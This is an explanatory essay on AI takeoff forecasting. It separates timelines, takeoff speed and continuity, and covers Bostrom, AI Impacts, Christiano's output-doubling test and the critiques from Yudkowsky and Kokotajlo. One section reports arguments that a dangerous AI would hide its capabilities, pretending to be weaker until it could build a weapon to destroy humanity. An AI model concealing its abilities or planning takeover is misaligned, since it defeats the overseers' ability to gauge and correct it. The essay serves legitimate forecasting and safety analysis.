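# Takeoff speed, takeoff continuity and AI timelines: how three questions get confused

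## Arrival date, speed and continuity: three properties of one curve

AI forecasters try to predict when AI will reach certain levels of ability and how it will get from one level to the next. The two levels that come up most are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks. A timeline is the date at which AI reaches a named level, and people call it "short" if they expect that date soon and "long" if they expect it late. Takeoff is the rise of AI from a named starting level to a much higher one, often from near AGI to near superintelligence.

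The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "explosion". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) quotes his guess that "only a very short transition period" would separate a world without such machines from a world full of them. Good was guessing how long the transition would take, but later writers often confused this with the claim that AI would skip the levels in between. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), distinguishes the two claims but notes that people often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably.

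### A curve with two milestones

AI progress can be drawn as a rising curve on a graph, with calendar time on the horizontal axis and some measure of AI capability on the vertical axis. A and B are two levels of capability, with B higher than A. A might be AGI and B superintelligence, though any two levels will do. T(A) is the date when the curve first reaches A, and T(B) is the date when it first reaches B.

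The timeline for A is T(A), and the timeline for B is T(B). The duration of takeoff is T(B) − T(A), and the shorter it is, the faster the takeoff. Continuity depends on whether the curve passes through the intermediate levels or jumps over a large stretch of them at once.

All of this depends on which points are chosen as A and B. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, start takeoff at roughly human-level AI but offer two possible endpoints, either when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or when AI does almost all economically productive work. The world could reach those two points years apart. Kokotajlo, in a note for the research group AI Impacts, says the criteria for whether takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. A forecast of a "two-year takeoff" therefore means little until the forecaster specifies both the start and the end.

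### Why people care

The arrival date determines how long people have to prepare. Shah and colleagues, who set out Google DeepMind's approach to safety, find it plausible that by 2030 developers will build AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore concentrate on protections that engineers can quickly add to current methods of building AI, and leave out foundational research that might take many years to produce results. Someone confident that such AI will arrive in the 2050s would have reason to divide the effort differently.

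Speed matters because it determines how long people have to react once the rise has begun. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give two main reasons to want a slow takeoff. First, safety researchers today do not know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work may not apply to the systems that get built. During a long takeoff they could study the actual systems, which might make their work several times more valuable. Second, concern would spread through society and might bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. These figures are order-of-magnitude guesses, but it is hard to dispute that a slower takeoff would increase both the value and the amount of safety work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore recommend that people try to bring about a slow takeoff, but that safety researchers mostly prepare for a fast one, because so little other work would get done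 in that case that each extra piece would matter more.

Governments would also be short of time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years, consequential decisions would come in rapid succession, many of them hard to reverse. Its examples include new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI.

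Continuity also matters because it lets people learn from slightly weaker systems. If AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, Shah and colleagues think it very likely that developers would have failed to foresee some major problem. With smaller steps, developers can test a safety method on each generation and find out which of their assumptions fail. They can also plan for just the next few steps and leave planning for more powerful systems until later.

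The value of these lessons is uncertain. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the chance to experiment with precursors as an advantage of slow takeoff, but its confidence depends on whether the dangers of a superhuman AI resemble those of an AI with, say, twice human capabilities. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* raises a similar worry that AGI might differ so much from earlier, narrower systems that the safety methods people developed on those systems stop working. So although a smooth curve guarantees that weaker systems will exist, they may not be good models of the stronger ones.

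### Bostrom's classes of speed

The best-known scale for takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which classifies takeoffs by how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists his three classes: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days.

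He sorted the scenarios by duration because it affects which responses are feasible. A parliament could pass a law during a twenty-year takeoff but not during a twenty-hour one. "Slow" in this older usage refers only to duration, whereas Paul Christiano's 2018 test defines slow takeoff by the growth of world output.

Bostrom's own curve has more than two marks on it. Machine intelligence passes the human level, then "crossover", the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions. Later it matches the whole of human civilization, and finally it reaches what he called strong superintelligence. He wrote the slope of the curve as a fraction:

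rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Bostrom expected optimization power to grow after human level, first because success would attract money and attention and then because the machine would join in the work. He expected recalcitrance to stay level or fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. Commenters on the reading group's summary call this case weak. They argue that many projects attract more effort over time without supplying most of their own inputs, and that developers would probably have used up the easy gains, such as buying more hardware or having the machine read the internet, before reaching human level.

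Sources also draw the class boundaries differently, so it is safer to give a takeoff's length than its class. Bostrom would call a six-month takeoff moderate, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it fast, since their fast takeoffs can last months. CeSIA describes slow takeoff as improvement over "months or years".

### Measuring a jump in years

Continuity needs a measure too, because almost any technology advances in steps if one looks closely enough. The usual measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which searched the history of technology for sudden leaps. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected from the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came.

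AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* works through a case. Five years ago some technology stood at 600 units, and it had been gaining two units a year. Now a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units amounts to 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have really passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a steady yearly rate the rule is:

size of jump = (new level − last level) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last measurement

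The subtraction at the end excludes progress that only catches up with the expected trend. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes the century's expected progress in a day, the rule gives zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it puts progress at least about ten years ahead of trend, and "large" if it is at least a hundred. The best chess programs improved suddenly in 2007, but AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts that jump at only a little over five years, too small to count as substantial. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of trend. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 contained at least one substantial discontinuity. That share is a loose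 upper bound on how common such jumps are, because the researchers picked trends where they suspected one.

The rule measures jumps in level. A curve can also jump in rate, bending sharply upward without skipping any level. Both can happen together: in 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft beat the airspeed trend by 19 years, and the record then rose by 129 miles per hour each year, compared with 16 before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts a sudden change of either kind as discontinuous. By that standard Bostrom's curve has two breaks, one around human level and one at crossover, even though it need not skip any level. Neither bend would count by itself under AI Impacts' measure. From here on, "discontinuity" means a jump in level.

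### Four paths

An invented example shows that date, duration and continuity can vary independently. A is 0 and B is 100 on an index of capability, and each date means the start of that year. Three paths climb evenly from A to B. On Path 4, capability gains 4 points a year until 2030, jumps from 8 to 58 in one week, and then climbs a little over 5 points a year to B.

| Path | AI reaches A | AI reaches B | Duration of takeoff | Largest jump |
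|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 2038 | 10 years | None; about 0.2 points in any week |
| 2 | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year | None; about 2 points in any week |
| 3 | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year | None; about 2 points in any week |
| 4 | 2028 | 2038 | 10 years | 50 points in one week, or about 12.5 years of earlier progress |

A forecaster who is certain that AI will reach A in 2028 could still be on Path 1, where B is ten years away, or Path 3, where it is one year away. If she is instead certain that takeoff will last a year, both Path 2 and Path 3 are possible. People have six more years to prepare on Path 2 than on Path 3, but the same amount of time to react.

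AI reaches A six years later on Path 2 than on Path 1, but it reaches B three years earlier. Someone who means AGI by "timelines" will therefore be right to say that Path 2 has the longer ones, and someone who means superintelligence will be right to say that Path 1 does.

Paths 1 and 4 have the same two dates but give developers different experience along the way. On Path 1 developers can study a system at level 20, then one at 30, then one at 40. On Path 4 they go from 8 to 58 in a week and never see anything in between. A smooth path can also leave them little time to study a system if progress is fast. On Path 3 a system at level 90 exists for only about five weeks before B, compared with a year on Path 1.

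### What a jump implies about speed

Continuity and speed are logically linked in only one way. If a jump starts below A and ends above B, takeoff can last no longer than the jump, so it is fast by definition. But a fast takeoff doesn't require a jump, and a smaller jump doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. On Path 4, a jump covers half the distance from A to B, yet takeoff still lasts ten years because progress over the other half is slow.

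Whether a jump spans both milestones depends on where someone puts them. If we move the milestones on Path 4 to 10 and 55, both fall inside the jump, and takeoff lasts less than a week. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every point of the curve while one calls it a ten-year takeoff and the other calls it a takeoff of a few days.

A curve without jumps may take a century or an afternoon to get from A to B, so continuity does not determine speed. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats "fast but continuous" as a separate possibility, and holds that a short gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI does not make a takeoff discontinuous. CeSIA draws all four combinations of slow or fast with continuous or discontinuous. Progress can also be gradual up to A and fast afterwards. Issawiki describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually until it is somewhat below human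 level and then, past some threshold, takes off very fast.

The distinction gets hard to apply at high speeds. AI Impacts considers a feedback loop in which each improvement to AI speeds up the next. Strictly speaking, this involves no discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, but if growth sped up enough, it would look much like one to the people living through it. The measuring rule has the same problem. Suppose AI on Path 3 had been gaining 4 points a year before 2028. Someone who measures once a year would find a gain of 100 points between the start of 2028 and the start of 2029. That is 25 years of progress at the earlier rate, made in one year, which the rule counts as a discontinuity of 24 years. Someone who measures every week would find a first gain of about 2 points, or half a year of progress at the earlier rate, which the rule does not count as a discontinuity.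 The entry "none" for Path 3 is therefore correct only for the weekly observer.

### What the axes change

People often argue about takeoff from the shape of a graph, which depends on the vertical scale. Suppose a measure grows tenfold each year, from 1,000 when AI reaches A to 1,000,000 when it reaches B. On an ordinary axis, about 90 percent of the rise falls in the last year, so the curve looks flat and then shoots up. On a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same height, the curve is a straight line. Takeoff lasts three years on both, because any rescaling that keeps higher levels above lower ones leaves the dates of A and B unchanged. Steepness on the page is therefore weak evidence about takeoff speed, which depends on the time between those dates.

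Rescaling does change how much of the gap a jump covers. On the example's index, the jump on Path 4 covers half the distance from A to B, but on another index of the same systems it might cover a tenth or nine tenths. AI Impacts avoids deciding which index is the true one by converting the jump into years, but the result then depends on the trend someone fits to the years before the jump.

In Path 4, the 50-point leap equals 12.5 years of progress at the recent rate of 4 points a year. If capability had risen at that rate only since 2020, and at 1 point a year in the decade before, an analyst who averaged over both decades would get 2.5 points a year, and the leap would equal 20 years of progress. An analyst who thought the curve was bending upward and would have kept bending would get less than 12.5 years, perhaps below the ten-year mark.

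In real data, the size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on which past trend is assumed. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was far larger than any ship before it. AI Impacts puts it around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, by a constant percentage each year. On a hyperbolic trend, in which the percentage itself keeps rising, the ship is only 11 or 13 years early, depending on whether size is measured by tonnage or displacement. Similarly, land speed records show no substantial discontinuity when compared with a single straight line through the whole history, but they show four, of 12 to 25 years each, when compared with a series of separate lines.

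When AI Impacts looks for discontinuities in progress, its researchers assume a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly form some other shape, and they start a new trend at the third point when progress seems to have moved to a faster pace. They call a jump "robust" if it clearly departs from a well-established trend. Only 20 of the 88 substantial discontinuities they found passed that test. I would trust a claimed jump in AI about as much as the trend it is measured against, and any claim of the form "ten years of progress at once" is incomplete without the metric and the period used to fit the trend.

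Shah and colleagues define continuity against the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power, data and research effort, rather than against calendar time, and they make no assumption about the pace in calendar time. The two definitions give different results once AI systems do the research themselves. If automated researchers did years' worth of work in one week, capability could jump on a graph against time but rise smoothly on a graph against research effort. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance of such a jump in calendar time if AI reaches expert level at machine-learning research, and they would still call the progress approximately continuous.

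Shah and colleagues can accept some sudden jumps in capability, even when progress is measured against inputs rather than time, provided that the jumps are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model should not go from incapable to reliable at a task in a single step, and a sudden gain should be confined to a narrow skill. But people do not get more time to respond just because progress is smooth relative to inputs. A developer on Path 4 would still have only one week between level 8 and level 58, however much machine labour went into that week. This is why Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to take over much of the safety work during such a period.

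## Christiano's 2018 test: "slow takeoff" defined by the growth of world output

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed another way to classify takeoffs in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He used the growth of world output, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year, rather than the time AI takes to climb between two levels of capability. He called takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. He expected the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and so on. He thought output growth was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

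### Growth rates and the meaning of "before"

Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19 percent a year, since 1.19⁴ is about 2, and in one year if it grows by 100 percent. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). The question is therefore whether the economy spends some time at growth rates in between or goes almost directly from ordinary growth to doubling in a year.

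The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. If the two could overlap, almost any growing economy would pass the test, however suddenly its growth changed. For example, if output grows by 3 percent a year for three years and then doubles in the fourth, it grows by a factor of about 2.2 over the four years, so the four-year doubling is complete several weeks before the one-year doubling. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) uses the strict, non-overlapping reading, and so does everything below.

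### Two smooth paths

The table gives two invented paths for world output, both starting at 100. Output grows continuously through each year, so it never jumps from one level to another.

| Year | Early-rise path: growth | Early-rise path: output at year's end | Late-rise path: growth | Late-rise path: output at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
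| 3 | 25% | 144 | 6% | 112 |
| 4 | 60% | 231 | 30% | 146 |
| 5 | 110% | 485 | 120% | 322 |

On the early-rise path, output more than doubles over years 1 to 4 and then more than doubles again in year 5. The four-year doubling comes first, so takeoff is slow. On the late-rise path, output grows by only 46 percent over the first four years before more than doubling in year 5, so takeoff is fast. The results are the same if we also check intervals that begin partway through a year.

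Neither result depends on a date, because year 1 could be 2027 or 2090. Christiano's definition concerns only the order of two events. It also separates takeoff speed from continuity. The late-rise path has no jumps but still counts as fast. An economy that grew by 20 percent a year for five years and then became ten times larger overnight would count as slow, because its output would double over the first four years, before the first one-year doubling began.

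A "slow" takeoff could be over in five years, if the one-year doubling directly followed the four-year doubling. Christiano wrote that the process would take only a few years. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the word "slow" because people will predictably misread it as implying longer timelines.

The version with eight-year and two-year intervals can give a different result for the same economy. On the early-rise path, output first doubles within two years in years 3 and 4. An eight-year doubling would come before that only if output had grown by nearly 10 percent a year in the six years before year 1. If it grew by 5 percent instead, the path passes the four-year test but fails the eight-year one. A forecaster who predicts a slow takeoff "by Christiano's definition" should therefore say which pair of intervals she means, although most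 people mean four years and one year.

### When gradual progress looks fast in output

Steady AI progress could easily produce a path like the late-rise one. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part grows much faster than the rest but starts very small, it barely affects total output for years. By the time it does, AI may be close to transforming the whole economy. Progress would then look fast when measured by output, even though it was slow in technical terms.

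Christiano replied with a simple model. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output multiplies by the same factor every year. If H is human output, A is AI output and r is that factor, total output doubles over the next year when:

H + rA = 2(H + A), which gives A = H / (r − 2)

If AI output triples every year (r = 3), the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do. The table compares three rates, with human output held at 100.

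| AI output each year | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Total output then | Total output four years earlier | Growth over those four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies by 2.5 | 200 | 300 | 105 | 2.9-fold |
| Triples | 100 | 200 | 101 | 1.98-fold |
| Quadruples | 50 | 150 | 100 | 1.5-fold |

Tripling is almost exactly at the boundary. It narrowly fails the test if human output is constant, but passes if human output grows by even 1 percent a year. Quadrupling fails even if human output grows by 3 percent a year. AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in all three cases, and a modest difference in its growth rate determines whether takeoff counts as slow or fast.

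Christiano thought that the economic output of general AI systems was growing by more than a factor of three a year when he wrote the reply. The model alone would then predict a fast takeoff, but he expected takeoff in the real economy to be slower than in the model for several reasons. People and AI systems may produce more together than the sum of what each would produce separately, which would bring some of the growth forward. Computers and large experiments cost money, so doubling the supply of research labour would not double research output. Part of AI's recent growth also came from rapidly rising investment, which gets harder to increase once it is in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

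Other effects would push the opposite way. AI companies might use a large share of their systems for AI research instead of spreading them across the economy. Progress could then accelerate when AI did the work of millions of people rather than billions, long before it made up half of world output. One commenter on the same post thinks people and AI will complement each other too little to matter for forecasts, but says they would expect a slow takeoff if they changed their mind about this.

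Christiano had given fast takeoff a 30 percent chance in 2018, and in the reply he raised this to 40 or 50 percent. Nearly all of that probability was now on scenarios close to the boundary, with less than 10 percent on much more abrupt ones. He thought the biggest uncertainty was how much revenue general AI would earn before it transformed the economy. If it earned tens of trillions of dollars, takeoff would very probably be slow. If it earned only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investments in AI. Christiano could therefore give "fast takeoff" a 50 percent chance and still be confident that AI will improve gradually.

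### Why Christiano expected a slow takeoff

Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would have almost as much impact. So before AI can make the economy double in a year, there should be less powerful AI that raises growth to, say, 50 percent. He guessed that years would separate the two, rather than months or decades.

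The result depends on the length of that gap. After ordinary growth of 3 percent a year, about eighteen months of growth at 50 percent a year would complete a four-year doubling. Six months would not, since output would have grown only about 36 percent over the four years. Takeoff could therefore be fast even if "very powerful AI comes first" is true.

Christiano expects a long enough gap partly for commercial reasons. If a company could raise money for an AI able to take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier for an AI that would radically transform the world, and made large profits in the meantime. In *Takeoff Speeds* he acknowledged one major historical exception, nuclear weapons.

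Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of fast takeoff, thinks the exceptions are the relevant cases. He went through Christiano's essay in September 2021, and the two then argued about it for several hours. Their most basic disagreement was about whether similar technology has similar effects (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky accepts that an earlier system might contain 95 percent of the technology of a world-changing one, but denies that it must have even 10 percent of the impact. For example, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency used almost all of its ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one successor on average and grows if it produces slightly more, so a tiny change in the design makes a huge difference.

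His favourite case is the chimpanzee, which has nearly all of the human brain's machinery but no industry. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could still bring a large gain in those abilities, whereas AI developers are looking for such gains and would take them as soon as they could. Alexander concludes that people should not put too much weight on the chimpanzee comparison. That seems right, but it only removes one argument for a sudden change. Whether an AI somewhat below the decisive level would be useful for years or for weeks depends on how AI works, and neither man could point to a case that settles it.

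### Precedents in economic history

Christiano also draws support from the long record of world output. In *Hyperbolic growth* he lists how long output took to double after AD 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. The sharpest drop from one doubling to the next was from 600 years to 200, a factor of three. A fast takeoff would require a doubling more than four times as fast as any before it.

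AI Impacts went back further to see whether that had ever happened. Its researchers took estimates of world output from Wikipedia, mostly the work of the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date they checked how long output had taken to double, and whether it had ever doubled within four times that period before the doubling began. They found two apparent cases in which it had not:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
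- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. This period includes the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC.

The growth after 1300 also nearly counts, since output doubled in three centuries after failing to double in the previous 1,200 years. It falls short because output had doubled over an earlier 1,200-year interval, ending in AD 1200. World output also fell between 1100 and 1300, which suggests that some of the later growth was recovery.

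The ancient figures are too rough to be strong evidence. Records for the older case are so sparse that AI Impacts had to infer the missing doubling from a slow earlier growth rate, at which output would have taken around 45,000 years to double. A comment on Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* illustrates the uncertainty. If output had doubled every 500 years from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have grown about 4,000-fold. The commenter thinks that is clearly too much and puts the standard estimates, which they call "kind of made-up", nearer fifty-fold.

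A fast takeoff may therefore have happened before, in the relative sense that growth suddenly became more than four times as fast. The Industrial Revolution, however, was slow by the same rule. The possible fast takeoffs took thousands of years, so they are poor evidence about how an economy would behave if it were about to double in twelve months.

### Does a slow takeoff bring more impact sooner?

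Christiano also wrote that slow takeoff, so defined, seems to mean that AI has a larger impact on the world, and sooner, since the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligence. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He objected that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable is not fixed, because it depends on the same beliefs about AI that make someone expect a slow or a fast takeoff.

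Two hypothetical forecasters, Anna and Ben, both expect superintelligence in 2035. Anna expects ordinary growth until then, while Ben expects six years of accelerating growth first. Ben therefore expects more impact sooner than Anna does, as Christiano says. A third forecaster, Carla, expects growth to start accelerating in 2034 and superintelligence to arrive in 2042. She expects slightly more impact than Anna does in 2034 but much less in 2036. Yudkowsky thinks people who believe in slow takeoff usually have a view like Carla's.

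Yudkowsky is right on this point. "Sooner" follows only if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both scenarios, and the output test doesn't require that. A separate argument holds that gradual takeoff would make AGI arrive earlier, but it depends on premises about how hard AGI is to build. His objection does not affect the forecast of a slow takeoff, however. Ben and Carla both expect one, and either could be right.

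An early date for explosive growth can also make the test much harder to pass. If someone expects the first one-year doubling to start in January 2030, the last four-year interval that could end by then started in January 2026. If output grows by 3 percent in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25 percent in each of the next three years to double by January 2030. Anyone who expects explosive growth that soon, but doesn't expect a boom on that scale first, expects a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

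### Yudkowsky's economy that barely moves

In his published exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky describes his main expectation as "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". At 5 percent a year, output grows by only 22 percent in four years, so there would be no four-year doubling before everyone died. There might be no one-year doubling either, in which case the test would give no result. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by counting an AI's consumption of the solar system over a few days as the first one-year doubling, which makes his scenario a fast takeoff.

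He has several reasons for thinking that capable AI would leave output almost unchanged. Much of the economy is limited by regulatory approval rather than by invention. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, for example, but companies then spend years getting approval to sell it. He thinks an AI able to end the world could also drive a car, but that the world might end a few years before regulators approved the car. World output also tends to return to its trend after a disturbance. An AI that builds its own advanced machinery would escape those constraints all at once.

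A dangerous AI might also hide what it can do. Yudkowsky argues that a system that expected to conceal only 95 percent of its plans would wait to act until it was certain of concealing all of them. Alexander gives a simplified version in which an AI's IQ doubles every six months. At an IQ of 200, it works out that it needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so it pretends to be weaker for a year. Its capability rises smoothly during that year, but the rise doesn't appear in economic statistics.

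Christiano replied that regulation might hold back some countries but probably not the whole world, and that factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and data centres could all be improved a great deal. Countries that refused the new technology might change their minds when others began growing by 20 or 30 percent a year. He expected investment in AI research to reach perhaps trillions of dollars before the end, which would make it hard for one project to leap far ahead.

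He also argued that AI would naturally overtake human researchers when it worked about as fast as they did, not when it could first double its own capability in seconds. Once AI had made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, it might take another six months to double the speed again, then three months, and so on. This is a strong reply to the claim that research must jump from nothing to explosive speed, but a weaker defence of the output test. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit within a single year. World output could double over four years before this happened only if AI had already been raising growth elsewhere in the economy for some time.

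Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something they could check earlier. Christiano suggested world output growing 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve but said it was consistent with his view. He would accept it as evidence for Christiano's view if the growth was clearly due to AI and not a rebound from a pandemic. A bet on it would still be lopsided, because Christiano could win while the economy was growing, but Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended. The original test has the same defect, since people could recognize a slow takeoff once output had doubled in four years but could confirm a fast one only after output had doubled in one year.

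### Kokotajlo's case against output

Daniel Kokotajlo objects to output as a measure even if all the numbers are available. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that forecasters should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. The AI capabilities that bring about that point may be quite different from those that accelerate growth, and each would take effect after its own delay, so there is no strong reason for the two to coincide. He thinks there is a good chance that the point of no return would come years before growth accelerated, though he accepts that it could come years after.

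Kokotajlo gives the European empires as a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. It was already fairly clear that European culture would dominate the world, and others could do little to change that. Yet world output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo admits that the comparison is far from perfect. One case shows that control can change hands on a very large scale before growth speeds up, but not that it usually does.

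Kokotajlo would judge takeoff speed the same way, by what happens before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give people warning, whether people recognise the risk, how varied the AI systems are, how widely power is spread, and how strange the world has become. Suppose companies take several years to deploy new AI throughout the economy, but a hostile AI needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. Takeoff could then be slow by Kokotajlo's standard, because people would have years of gradual progress and many warnings, but fast by Christiano's, because disaster would come before output accelerated.

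Output can mislead in the other direction too. Yudkowsky imagines a fairly crude AI that persuades voters on social media to open borders and allow more housing, which doubles world output over four years before anyone builds AGI. Takeoff would count as slow because of this policy-driven boom, even if the AGI arrived without any useful precursor.

The way statisticians measure output adds a further problem. Suppose they track the cost of a fixed basket of goods, and AI lowers the price of only half of it, by value. If that half becomes ten times cheaper, the same spending buys about 1.8 times as many baskets. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the same spending still buys just under twice as many. A vast difference in what AI can do would hardly affect measured growth, because the goods AI had not made cheaper would account for nearly all of the basket's cost.

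Christiano was not persuaded when he and Kokotajlo discussed the argument. He still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because companies could develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies and so deploy each one widely before a substantially better version appeared. If he is right, output would be a reasonable measure of danger. Kokotajlo's argument doesn't rule this out, but it means that anyone who uses the test this way needs to defend an assumption about deployment as well as one about AI.

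Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 70 percent using an intuitive idea of takeoff speed, and at about 85 percent using output doublings. His beliefs about how AI would develop were the same in both cases; only the definition changed. He cited a list of conditions for a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, which Rob Bensinger had written while setting out Yudkowsky's view. AI must be able to double world output in four years without becoming superintelligent sooner. People must also choose to build such AI and use it across a wide range of industries, and regulators must let them. Any of these conditions could fail even if AI improved gradually.

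## The argument over the words "slow" and "fast"

Kokotajlo explained that he gave two probabilities for a fast takeoff because he was using two definitions. Most people who talk about "slow takeoff" don't say which definition they mean. In September 2024 this led to an argument on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers have long debated takeoff. A writer called Raemon started it with the post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*.

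### Raemon's complaint

For a long time, Raemon took "slow takeoff" to mean that advanced AI would come later, while other people used it to mean that progress would be smooth. He thinks Christiano popularized the term. Christiano expected both long timelines and a smooth takeoff, so his forecasts did little to help readers tell the two meanings apart.

Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff, the kind called "slow", to finish at an earlier date, because AI would contribute to AI research earlier. Alexander makes a stronger claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*: a slow takeoff is in some sense necessarily faster, because its curve is above the fast takeoff's at every point on the same graph. A higher curve does reach every level sooner, but the takeoff may still last longer.

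Raemon worried most about policymakers who were just starting to pay attention to AI. He expected the words to lead many of them to confuse smoothness with timelines, and he offered to bet money that this would have real-world consequences. One commenter was willing to bet against him, depending on the terms, and suggested betting on whether a US president would use "slow takeoff" in a speech about where AI was heading. That would be a very demanding test, since officials could misunderstand a briefing without ever repeating the phrase in public. Raemon's worry was plausible, but he named no official who had made the mistake.

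The replies to Raemon's post contain better evidence of confusion among people closer to the field. One commenter remembers being told that Yudkowsky's view was science fiction and that Christiano's slow takeoff was much more sensible. The commenter would point out that Christiano's version resembled the Industrial Revolution at a hundred times the speed. If the Industrial Revolution lasted about 150 years, the "slow" takeoff would last eighteen months. Another reader had to reread to work out that Raemon seemed to use "slow" and "fast" to mean "far away" and "soon".

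In a related LessWrong discussion, the word "slow" hid a real disagreement. One participant said that slow takeoff had largely won the debate, since AI had been improving gradually. Another replied that the argument had always been about what happens once AI can do AI research, and was open to betting at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would turn out false. This participant doubted that world output would double before growth became far faster, because AI was improving much faster than it was producing economic value. Both could be right, since takeoff can still be fast by Christiano's output test even if progress has been smooth so far.

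### Steepness and arrival

Some readers thought "fast" was the right word. One commenter found it obvious from Raemon's graph that the "slow" curve was slower, because it was less steep. Suppose you can drive from Los Angeles to New York starting on Monday or fly there on Friday. The drive may get you there first because you leave earlier, but it would be odd to call the flight slower when it takes less time.

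Another participant replied by imagining a phone call in which a friend asks how soon you can be in New York, and you answer that the fastest flight arrives at 5 p.m. and the slowest at 2 p.m. The friend would be confused, because someone who asks "how soon" expects "fast" to mean "early". The first commenter answered that takeoff was more like taking an ice cream cake to a party. Whether the cake melts depends on how long the trip takes, so a faster train that arrives at five could be better than a slower car that arrives at two. But the commenter also accepted that "fast" misleads people when the conversation begins with timelines, and became more inclined to think the terminology was bad.

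The cake is a good comparison for anyone who cares how long people will have to react. Raemon's own title has the opposite problem, because it uses "even faster takeoff" to mean one that finishes earlier. Another commenter noted that they would have taken "faster" to mean steeper. A further reader correctly described the "slow" path on Raemon's graph as a faster timeline but a longer takeoff, though this again uses "faster" to mean "earlier".

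### A smooth takeoff that is short and late

Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and also accepted "soft" and "hard". One commenter disliked "smooth" because it leaves out what they saw as the key quantity, the time between the first AI that could be transformatively useful and the first that is clearly superhuman in general. They also cared about a narrower interval, from AI that can triple research and development labour to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete. Both intervals could be short even if capability rose smoothly.

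The same commenter listed other properties that people tend to run together:

- how long it takes to get from AI's first huge effects on the world, such as much higher economic growth, to very superhuman AI
- whether AI can keep speeding up its own progress through better software alone, or must also help produce more chips and energy
- whether progress comes from many small innovations or a few large ones
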